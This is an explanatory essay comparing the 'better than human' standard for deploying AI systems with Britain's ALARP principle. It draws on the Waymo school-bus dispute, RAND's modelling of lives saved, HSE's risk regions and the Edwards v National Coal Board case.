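# Better than human, or as safe as reasonably practicable: two standards for deploying AI

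## What the two standards ask

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding when a machine is safe enough to use. Two such rules often give different answers for AI systems that take over work from people, such as driving. Under the better-than-human standard, a company may deploy a system once it causes less harm than the humans it replaces. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a rule from British safety law, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

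Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries over some amount of driving, and an automated system causes 60 over the same amount on the same roads. Its engineers know of a fix that would reduce the 60 to 50. Under the better-than-human standard, the company may leave out the fix because 60 is less than 100. Under ALARP, whether 60 is acceptable depends on what the fix costs. If it costs £500,000, the company would pay £50,000 for each serious injury prevented and would struggle to justify refusing. If it costs £5 billion, the company would pay £500 million per injury and could reasonably leave the system as it is.

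The better-than-human standard compares only the 100 injuries that human drivers cause with the 60 that the AI causes. ALARP weighs the reduction from 60 injuries to 50 against the £500,000 price of the fix. Under ALARP, the company would have to install the fix whether human drivers caused 100 injuries or 1,000.

People have to use their judgement in the wide range between those two prices, and the law requires them to favour safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how in a short guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a safety measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Court of Appeal laid down this test in 1949 in *Edwards v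 National Coal Board*. HSE is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the wider framework behind them.

### Risk, baseline and residual risk

HSE's guide defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, and a risk as the likelihood that the hazard will cause that harm, together with a measure of how bad the harm would be. Engineers often combine likelihood and severity into one number. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define risk as the expected consequence of an activity. They multiply the probability of each outcome by its consequence and add the results. The 60 injuries in the example are a total of this kind. Such a total is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish 60 injuries spread over a year from 60 on one afternoon after a faulty software update.

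The baseline is the level of risk people compare the system with, here the 100 injuries that human drivers cause. It depends on which drivers one picks. If careful, sober drivers would cause only 55 injuries over the same distance, the same automated system is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

Residual risk is what remains after the safety measures are in place. Here it is 60 injuries without the fix and 50 with it. It never reaches zero while the activity goes on. HSE acknowledges in its guide that people will sometimes come to harm from a risk that is ALARP, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people".

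The safety duty falls on a dutyholder, whom HSE defines as the person or organisation that creates the risk. British dutyholders already owe this duty where AI affects health and safety at work. HSE expects them to carry out a risk assessment and put in place controls that reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". This is the wording of the statutes, and HSE treats it as meaning the same as ALARP.

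### May the system be deployed, and has the developer done enough?

People easily confuse these two questions. The better-than-human standard is a test for the first and ALARP is mainly a test for the second, so a company can meet one standard without meeting the other.

A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution may still have a system too dangerous to use. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* sets out British regulators' position that some risks are too serious to permit, whatever it would cost to reduce them. A developer that has done too little also does not always have to withdraw its product. HSE can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but its most common enforcement action is to give advice and require improvements in writing.

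A dispute in Austin, Texas, shows how the two standards can lead to different conclusions. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has a strong safety record compared with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurers' research institute IIHS, found that its driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile across four American cities. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, the overall crash rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

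On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by the company's cars since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

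Waymo declined. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo said a 17 November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it filed a voluntary recall to fix the fault, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also said it knew of no injuries, FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reported.

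Waymo was comparing its cars with human drivers, while the district was asking for a precaution. Even if Waymo's comparison was correct, it would not settle whether the benefits of a pause of about eight hours a day outweighed the downsides. The district's letter did not settle this either, because it gave no estimate of the downsides, which would include any injuries caused by the human drivers who carried Waymo's passengers in those hours. The district also insisted on a guarantee, which ALARP does not require.

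### The four combinations

A system can beat humans or not, and its risk can be ALARP or not.

| | Risk is ALARP | Risk is not ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| **Beats humans** | A driving system with the fix, where any further gain would cost billions | The same driving system without a cheap fix |
| **Worse than humans** | A model that reads weld X-rays in place of a costly inspector | A medical chatbot with no cheap handover to a nurse |

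The driving system that causes 50 injuries meets both standards if the only improvement left is, say, a second set of sensors that would cost billions and prevent one more injury. If it causes 60 injuries and the £500,000 fix is available but unused, it is safer than human drivers but not ALARP.

A good overall safety record can hide a glaring fault of this second sort. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated vehicles that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer than before, but the manufacturer could presumably make the vehicles stop at stop signs.

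A system can be ALARP and still be worse than a human. Di Francesco and colleagues describe a case close to this. Their model sorts X-rays of welds into sound welds and three kinds of flaw. On 246 test images, it passed nine flawed welds as sound, two of them cracked. They compare it with a human inspector who never makes a mistake, an assumption they call unrealistic but chose because it is the hardest test for the model. Because the inspector costs £350 an image, they also consider a hybrid in which the inspector checks only the images that the model classifies as showing one of the two more serious flaws. Assuming an even mix of flaws and counting the cost of failures, the hybrid is the cheapest option once about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

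This is plain cost-benefit analysis, and gross disproportion is harder to show. But with enough sound welds, the hybrid would probably pass that test too. On the paper's figures, for a batch of 1,000 welds of which 99% are sound, sending every image to the inspector would cost about £303,000 more on the sound welds and save about £17,000 on the flawed ones, a ratio of roughly eighteen to one. The result depends on what a failure costs. In the paper's model, a major failure costs about £240,000 on average, so a weld whose rupture could kill someone would need a new calculation.

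Keeping the human is itself a safety measure, so an AI system that does worse than a human can meet the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) standard only where keeping the human would be impossible or grossly expensive. A model that reads chest X-rays in a remote clinic might qualify if no radiologist will work there. A strict better-than-human standard would exclude that model unless the regulator compared it with what patients there get now, which may be no reading at all.

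The chatbot fails both standards. It misses more emergencies than the telephone nurses it replaces, and its developer could have passed doubtful cases to a nurse at little cost.

### A threshold passed once and a duty that continues

In its simplest form, the better-than-human bar is a threshold, and the company may deploy once it shows that 60 is less than 100. ALARP is a duty that lasts as long as the risk does. Suppose the fix costs £5 billion at launch and the company rightly leaves it out. Three years later, the price has fallen to £500,000. The company now has to install the fix under ALARP, but not under the better-than-human bar, because the system still beats human drivers by 60 to 100.

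Under ALARP, dutyholders should review the available controls "from time to time", but HSE's guide lists as a fallacy the idea that they must raise standards continually. The best control on the market is not always reasonably practicable, and HSE accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be worth the cost. HSE will also accept looser controls if good evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people had thought. The allowance for old plant may help AI developers less than it helps factory owners, since a developer can often update every copy of its software at once.

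AI systems and their surroundings also change after release. Di Francesco and colleagues point out that new operating conditions or retraining can change which option carries the least risk. They want operators to revisit the safety case whenever its assumptions stop holding. In a safety case, a developer or operator sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

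A regulator could also apply the better-than-human bar repeatedly, for instance after each update, to catch a system that had become worse than human drivers. This would be laborious if the regulator relied on road mileage alone. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, notes in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that a statistical demonstration takes hundreds of millions of kilometres or more, and that engineers would have to repeat it with every change to the system. Even with repeated checks, the company would have no obligation to reduce its figure from 60 to 50 while the human figure stayed at 100.

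American recall law also provides for continuing oversight. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the school-bus recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo's overall crash record cannot settle the query, because the query concerns one defect and its remedy.

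### Four families of standard

The better-than-human bar is a relative standard that compares a new system with something already in use. Similar standards in transport are GAMAB, a French rule that a new system must be overall at least as good as the one it replaces, and "positive risk balance", the car industry's term for causing less total harm than human driving. ALARP compares the cost of the next safety measure with the risk it would remove. A duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP) leaves little or no room to consider cost. The European Commission used those words in its draft AI Act. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises that choice and favours a test of reasonableness such as ALARP. A fixed limit rules out any risk above a stated number, such as one death per so many million hours of use, however well or badly humans perform.

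Many developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use a relative standard. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they increasingly rely on "marginal risk", the difference between the risk with their model and the risk at a chosen baseline, though the baseline varies between developers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that ALARP could be useful to them too.

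## The case for a better-than-human bar

The main argument for deploying an AI system as soon as it beats humans is that waiting leads to avoidable deaths. While a safer machine sits unused, people keep doing the work and causing more harm than it would. The machine also improves through use, so the earlier it is deployed, the sooner it becomes far safer than people. If all of this is true, setting any bar higher than human performance will lead to deaths that a lower bar would have prevented.

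In driving, the harm that occurs while waiting for safer technology is large. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by RAND, a nonprofit American research institute. Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist at RAND, had already argued against waiting for perfection in *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015). She accepted that driverless cars may never be perfect, but they would not be drunk, tired or distracted, and she thought it "just too risky" to rely on human drivers for longer than necessary. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that perfection may be unattainable, or so expensive that demanding it would put the industry out of business, and then nobody would get the safer cars.

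### From French railways to German cars

Engineers judged new transport systems against old ones long before driverless taxis existed. The French rule is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). French law uses "equivalent" instead of "good", so officials now write GAME. A decree of 9 May 2003 imposed the rule on urban guided transport, such as metros and trams, according to STRMTG, the French government's technical service for the safety of these systems. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) also covers secondary railways.

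According to STRMTG, anyone who builds or alters such a system must keep overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties at least equivalent to the existing level. A new metro can therefore be less safe than the old one in some respect if it makes up for this elsewhere. Matching the existing level is enough, whereas the better-than-human bar requires an improvement.

On a railway, each new system becomes part of the existing safety level that the next one has to match, so the bar tends to rise. If the baseline is human driving, the bar may hardly move, since people may drive no better in 2040 than they do now. In France, STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) nevertheless applies the GAME principle to automated road transport of passengers and goods.

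Germany reached a similar rule on ethical grounds. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose fourteen members included a former constitutional judge as chair, an auxiliary bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under the second of the Commission's twenty rules (2017), licensing an automated system is "not justifiable unless" it can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The Commission calls this a positive balance of risks, and the car industry has adopted the idea as "positive risk balance".

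Rule 2 sets a minimum, though people often treat it as permission to deploy anything that beats humans. The word "unless" makes a reduction in harm necessary for a licence but not sufficient. The rule also states a more ambitious objective, which is to reduce harm "until it is completely prevented". But *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017), a summary of the report, calls automated driving "an ethical imperative" if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. The closest the Commission comes to this is Rule 6, which says only that introducing the technology "may be" ethically mandated if it can limit damage.

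Other rules require more than a positive balance. Even with a positive balance, Rule 3 excuses only residual risks that are "technologically unavoidable". Rule 5 calls for preventing accidents wherever practically possible. Under Rule 11, manufacturers must keep improving cars they have already delivered where this is possible and reasonable. A manufacturer that stopped improving its cars once they were safer than human drivers would meet the licensing condition in Rule 2 but break Rule 11.

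### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Kalra and David Groves quantified the argument in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (November 2017), which compared three policies for letting consumers use automated cars. The loosest policy allows cars on the market once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other two require them to be 75% or 90% safer, levels that some people might consider nearly perfect.

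Their model estimates how many people would die on the roads each year with automated cars and without them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what a user has to supply:

- how fast travel grows and how much safer ordinary cars become
- how quickly and how widely people adopt automated cars
- how the new cars affect the demand for travel
- how safe the new cars are at first and later on
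- whether manufacturers can upgrade cars already on the road.

Because the model does not predict any of these, Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 different futures. In the short term, the loosest policy saved more lives under "nearly all conditions", according to the report as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives; it saved about the same number at best and over half a million fewer at worst.

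RAND illustrates the result with two of these futures.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | From release |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Consumers adopt the late cars in 30 years instead of 40 because the cars are so good when they arrive, but the late cars still do not catch up.

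A rough calculation, which assumes that adoption and safety both rise in straight lines, shows where the difference of 520,000 lives comes from. The share of road deaths the cars prevent in a given year is their share of all miles multiplied by their safety advantage. In 2035, for example, the early cars drive 30% of miles and are 90% safer, so they prevent 27% of the deaths that would otherwise happen that year. Over the whole period to 2070, early release prevents 21 years' worth of road deaths and late release about 11, which is close to RAND's own ratio of nearly two to one.

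Only 1.4 of those 21 years' worth come before 2035. The cars save few lives at first because there are not many of them and they are only slightly safer than people. Most of the benefit arrives decades later, when very safe cars have had longer to spread.

RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a company that develops automated vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the report.

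### What the estimate depends on

Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster once many people use them, because developers' machine learning relies on experience of different roads and weather, which a small test fleet gathers slowly. They consider rapid improvement without widespread use implausible. Even if they are wrong, waiting could mean more deaths. If engineers could make cars 90% safer by 2035 without selling any, holding the cars back until then would, on the straight-line assumptions, prevent about 14 years' worth of deaths by 2070. Early deployment would prevent 21, because adoption would start 15 years sooner. Waiting would prevent as many deaths only if engineers could reach that level of safety by about 2025.

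But developers can gather experience without mass sale. Waymo has done it with fleets of taxis, which a regulator can confine to certain cities or take off the road. Putting the cars into use can also spread mistakes. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on how safe automated vehicles should be, and their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), includes a warning from the accountancy firm KPMG that machine learning can magnify an error in a way that does not happen with human error. More miles of driving help only if somebody finds the faults in the data and corrects them.

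The public's reaction could change the calculation more. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", with perhaps the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right standard is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Under the straight-line assumptions, a backlash would have to delay the whole timetable by about 14 years before waiting for near-perfect cars became the better choice, provided those cars caused no backlash themselves.

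That is hard to predict, but there are reasons to expect people to be less forgiving of machines than of human drivers. The Law Commissions point out that society does not just put up with deaths caused by bad drivers. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales sent 3,214 people to prison for causing death or serious injury by driving. If the bar were average human performance, an automated car could occasionally crash as a drunk driver might, and the regulator would count the crash as within tolerance.

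In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets called for automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full-scale commercial deployment, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*. People bereaved or otherwise affected by serious crashes founded the American group in 2014. Ten times safer means 90% less harm, the strictest level Kalra and Groves tested. The group would apply this standard only to full-scale deployment, which could leave room for smaller fleets to learn in the meantime.

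Even without a backlash, an automated car saves lives only if it is safer than whatever its passengers would have used instead. The average crash rate includes drunk drivers, so Goodall (2021) describes a car that matches it as "somewhere between drunk and sober". Careful drivers might therefore gain nothing by switching to a car that is 10% better than average. People who gave up public transport could be much less safe. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites the transport analyst Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. On that figure, someone who left the bus for a car 10% safer than a human-driven one would face nine times the risk of death.

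Human driving can also become safer by other means. *Selling AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that promoters present autonomous vehicles as the only solution to road deaths and so crowd out discussion of the alternatives. Kalra and Groves allow for safer ordinary cars in their model, but its estimate of lives saved in any one run is only as realistic as the user's assumptions about a future without automated cars.

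Extra travel matters most for cars that only just pass the bar. If a car is 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in miles cancels the benefit, but if it is 90% safer, people would have to travel ten times as far to cancel it. The worry has some basis, since Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than human-driven Uber and Lyft cars, according to a July 2026 report that Streetsblog USA describes. They add tens of thousands of vehicle miles every day. Some added travel is a benefit, for instance to people who cannot drive, but a regulator who counts only crashes per mile would miss any deaths the added travel causes.

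### A target that developers and the public can understand

Companies also defend the bar because it gives them a definite target. The Law Commissions asked whether automated vehicles should be safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, or as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Of 89 respondents, 24 chose the average driver, 22 the careful one and five the driver who is never at fault. The rest suggested variations on these standards or something else.

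Mobileye, which develops driving systems, called beating the human average "a good and realistic goal". It roughly estimated from American statistics that a human driver has an accident about once in 50,000 hours of driving. Another developer, Five AI, wanted machines eventually to be clearly safer than human drivers, but feared that too high a standard at the outset would be "an unachievable hurdle" and leave the market to a few companies. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry's trade body, thought such a standard would "result in needless casualties".

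Uber argued that known safety targets would provide "interim clarity for developers on their progress" and give consumers "a basis for appreciating that an AV is safe enough for their needs". This is an advantage over a standard that depends on the cost of each possible improvement. Most people can understand the claim that a car causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, and a journalist can check it against published figures.

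These companies would all benefit from an easier route to market, but that does not make them wrong. The greater difficulty is showing in advance that they have met the target. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering company, told the Law Commissions that a statistically valid comparison is not feasible before deployment, and that until then it would treat the standard as "a guiding philosophy" rather than a test. The bar is therefore clearer for judging cars already in use than for deciding whether to allow them onto the road.

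Several respondents did not want the bar to be the only requirement. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders favoured "a positive risk balance while avoiding unreasonable risks", followed by continuous improvement. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, suggested starting at 5% safer than humans and asking for another 5% every other year. This would keep the target simple while making manufacturers improve, although a fixed timetable could require too little when fixes are cheap and too much when they are expensive. The Law Commissions treated a positive risk balance as the minimum and left ministers free to ask for more.

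### Is beating humans enough?

Kalra and Groves compared policies that differ in how safe a car must be when it first reaches consumers. Their results are good evidence against making everyone wait for near-perfect cars. But the study did not compare a manufacturer that installs cheap fixes with one that leaves them out, so it is not evidence that a company has done enough once its cars are safer than human drivers.

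The results also do not show that human performance is the right place for the bar. Suppose that the cars released in 2020 are 10% more dangerous than human drivers but still become 90% safer by 2035. On the straight-line assumptions, the number of deaths prevented by 2070 falls by less than 1%, because few people use the cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. If only the total over 50 years mattered, a regulator should release these cars too. Yet nobody argued during the Law Commissions' project for accepting more road injuries in return for the technology's other benefits. Anyone who insists on the human level as a minimum needs a further reason, such as the unfairness of endangering today's pedestrians for the sake of later ones.

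Medicine is a precedent for accepting some delay. The security specialist Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the objection that a drug company cannot avoid the rules on trials by arguing that people would die of cancer in the meantime. The comparison is imperfect, because a trial is partly meant to test whether the drug works, while the better-than-human bar assumes that the system has already shown its worth. But regulators do accept delay in exchange for other things, including knowledge of what a product does, and the lives lost while waiting have to be weighed against those gains.

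Whether a safety fix justifies delaying release depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose the system from the earlier example causes 60 injuries a year where human drivers cause 100, and a fix would reduce the 60 to 50. If the company holds the system back for a month to install the fix, human drivers cause about three more injuries than the unfixed system would have. The fix then prevents ten injuries a year, so it makes up for the delay in four months. If the fix takes three years, the delay causes 120 extra injuries, which take another twelve years to make up for. Often the company can release the system at once and send out the fix later as a software update, so the harm from delay is no reason to leave the fix out.

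## Where the ALARP duty comes from and how it works

In Britain, a company can be prosecuted for leaving out a cheap safety fix even if its overall safety record is excellent. This rule comes from coal mining, and Parliament later extended it to almost every kind of work.

### A rockfall in a coal mine

Edwards was a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The rock had a hidden flaw, and that stretch had no supports. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, mine owners had to keep the roof and sides of such roadways secure, but an owner could escape liability by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not reasonably shore up every roadway in its mines.

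In 1949 the Court of Appeal found for the widow. The Board had to justify leaving this particular road unsupported, and it had not shown that the cost of supports was out of proportion to the danger there. Lord Justice Asquith said, in words that HSE still quotes to its staff, that an owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

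Asquith added that the owner must make this computation before the accident (quoted in Bampton, 2025). An accident therefore does not prove that the owner should have done more, because the risk may have been tiny. But an owner who never considered the risk will struggle to prove afterwards that the precautions were not worth taking.

### From the mines to every workplace

A committee under Lord Robens reviewed British workplace safety law and reported in 1972. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, it concluded that ever more regulations and inspectors could not keep people safe, and that the main responsibility should lie with those who create risks and those who work with them.

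Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which relies more on broad duties than on detailed instructions. Under section 2, employers must ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 3, they owe a similar duty to other people whom their business may put at risk, such as a hospital's patients or a chemical plant's neighbours.

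Prosecutors can bring a case before anyone is hurt. Inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in cooling towers at London's Science Museum, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1993. The court upheld the conviction even though the prosecution had not proved that anyone outside had breathed in the bacteria, because "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. However, under the policy in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), companies need to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm.

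Section 40 of the Act reverses the usual burden of proof. Once the prosecution has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The standard is the balance of probabilities, which is lower than the one the prosecution must meet. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer is the one who knows what precautions it considered and what they would have cost.

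The burden of proof matters most when the facts are unclear. If nobody has worked out what a fix would cost or how many injuries it would prevent, the company would probably lose under section 40, but it would probably win if the prosecution had to prove that the fix was reasonable.

Some safety duties don't allow this defence. For example, employers must keep radiation doses below the legal limits, whatever it costs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that ALARP applies only to duties that contain the words "so far as is reasonably practicable".

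### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British formula too lenient and took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in Case C-127/05. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Governments could make exceptions only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, and for exceptional events whose consequences the employer could not have avoided with all due care. The Commission argued that employers were responsible for any harm outside those exceptions, whereas British law also let them avoid liability by showing that the cost of a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

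The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. Britain kept its wording, though the Court had not endorsed weighing safety against cost as the best approach.

### Three regions of risk

The test in *Edwards* sets no upper limit on risk. If every remaining precaution were ruinously expensive, an owner could pass it while running a mine that killed a tenth of its workers each year. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, asked HSE to publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. HSE published guidelines for nuclear power in 1988 and reissued them in 1992 after a consultation. In 2001, *Reducing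 risks, protecting people* extended the approach to all the industries HSE regulates.

By "tolerable", HSE does not mean acceptable to everyone. It means that society is willing to live with a risk to secure some benefit, in the confidence that the risk is worth taking and under proper control. HSE divides risks into three regions:

- **Unacceptable.** The activity must stop, whatever its benefits, unless its operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons for keeping it.
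- **Tolerable.** The activity may continue if the operator assesses the risk properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life. Inspectors do not usually press for more, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

HSE designed the framework to combine three principles that regulators elsewhere had used separately. The upper limit reflects the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Below it, HSE mainly weighs costs against benefits. In all three regions, it also considers what current technology can achieve. HSE thought none of these principles would work alone. For instance, a rule that always demanded the most advanced controls would require furniture manufacturers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

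HSE attached numbers to the regions only for risks of death.

| Guideline | Chance per year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | International agreements about the activities that are hardest to control |
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | A judgement that the limit should be ten times stricter than for workers |
| Top of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1,000,000 | A comparison with the ordinary risk of dying |
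| Upper limit for one accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | A ministerial decision about industrial sites on Canvey Island |

The workers' limit comes from the nuclear document, where HSE suggested that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of workers could tolerate for much of their working lives. The stricter public limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

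HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying. Even the farming figure is about a thirteenth of the workers' limit, so in practice the duty to keep reducing risk constrains these industries more than the limits do.

The boundary of one in a million a year is low compared with other risks people face. A person's chance of dying in any year, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million increases that risk by one part in 10,000. HSE notes that electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year and saves many more.

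A chemical plant might meet a limit on individual risk, because the risk to each neighbour is very small, and still be able to kill hundreds of them in one explosion. HSE based its separate limit for such accidents on Canvey Island, a heavily industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The limit therefore rests on a political decision about one place, and HSE warned that it might not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

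Inspectors have to extend this limit to accidents of other sizes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide to sites where a major chemical accident is possible, lowers the maximum frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for an accident that kills 500 or more is then a chance of 1 in 50,000 a year.

HSE gives an example of public concern outweighing both the individual risk and the balance of costs and benefits. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. Few people had died in such activities before, and governments normally reserve licensing for work such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. But the public expected a very high standard of care from companies that take children on adventures, and licensing of these companies began in 1996.

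### How inspectors judge compliance

Most companies never need to make Asquith's computation in full. HSE first asks whether they follow relevant good practice, meaning the precautions that HSE recognises as satisfying the law in that kind of case. It looks for these in legislation, official codes and guidance, technical standards, and guidance that an industry's representative body has agreed. A company may use other measures if it can show that they control the risk at least as well.

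Companies must follow good practice as a minimum, whatever their own risk estimates. In most circumstances, a factory must still fit a guard to a machine that its staff use for only an hour a week. A few companies take unusually strict precautions, but HSE tells inspectors not to enforce these on others until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice.

Sometimes good practice is not enough because the situation is complex or the technology is new. The company should then follow whatever good practice exists and consider what else it could do. HSE's withdrawn guide for chemical sites put this as two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The company has to list the possible measures and justify each one it leaves out.

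A company can settle clear cases with common sense. HSE expects a formal cost-benefit analysis mainly in high-hazard industries, or for new technology with potentially serious consequences, and even then the result is only one consideration in the decision. The closer a risk is to the unacceptable region, the more thorough the company's analysis must be.

Good practice can also go out of date. HSE reviews its decisions to see whether new knowledge or better technology justifies a higher standard. These reviews could produce a ratchet, in which each improvement becomes the minimum for the next project whether or not it is worth the money. This ratchet is the main complaint in the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review that the British government commissioned to speed up nuclear projects.

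One of the Taskforce's examples is a Japanese-designed reactor with a pool for spent fuel on its upper deck, a standard feature of that type. Some ONR inspectors objected because they treated the 30 cm limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design, as good practice. One alternative would have required a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the argument had taken a good deal of time and money.

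Radiation is another example. ONR starts with HSE's figure of one in a million and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of dying of cancer, however small the dose. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce says that companies and regulators treat 0.02 as a target, although officially it is only the level at which inspectors stop asking for further safety improvements.

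ALARP does not require standards to rise continually, so the Taskforce's examples are better evidence that people misapply ALARP than that the rule is flawed. But a company may find it cheaper to install an unnecessary filter than to argue with its regulator, and a rule that depends on judgement does little to protect the company from this.

### The previous way of doing the job

Neither the test in *Edwards* nor HSE's limits depend on how dangerous the job was before. An employer cannot defend itself under the 1974 Act merely by showing that its old process was more dangerous.

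A new system could be safer than people and still exceed HSE's limit for the public. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, out of a population of about 323 million, so the average American had roughly a 1 in 8,700 chance of dying on the road that year. If automated cars replaced every driver and were 10% safer, the chance would fall to about 1 in 9,700, still above the limit of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough, because HSE's limit is for risks that an industry imposes on people, and many of those who died had chosen to drive.

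The old way of working can still matter indirectly. HSE's guidance on hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, says that if a safety measure transfers risk to other people, inspectors should offset the added risk. By the same reasoning, if a proposed measure would switch off an automated system and have people do the work, the harm those people would cause counts against the measure.

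HSE also wants its decisions to "improve or at least maintain standards", which resembles the French GAMAB rule. But this aim applies to the regulator's decisions about what controls to require. It does not allow a company to stop reducing risk once it has matched the old level of safety.

### Plans to change the framework

*Reducing risks, protecting people* is now in the National Archives. In June 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework as web pages. The pressure to change the framework's principles comes from the nuclear industry.

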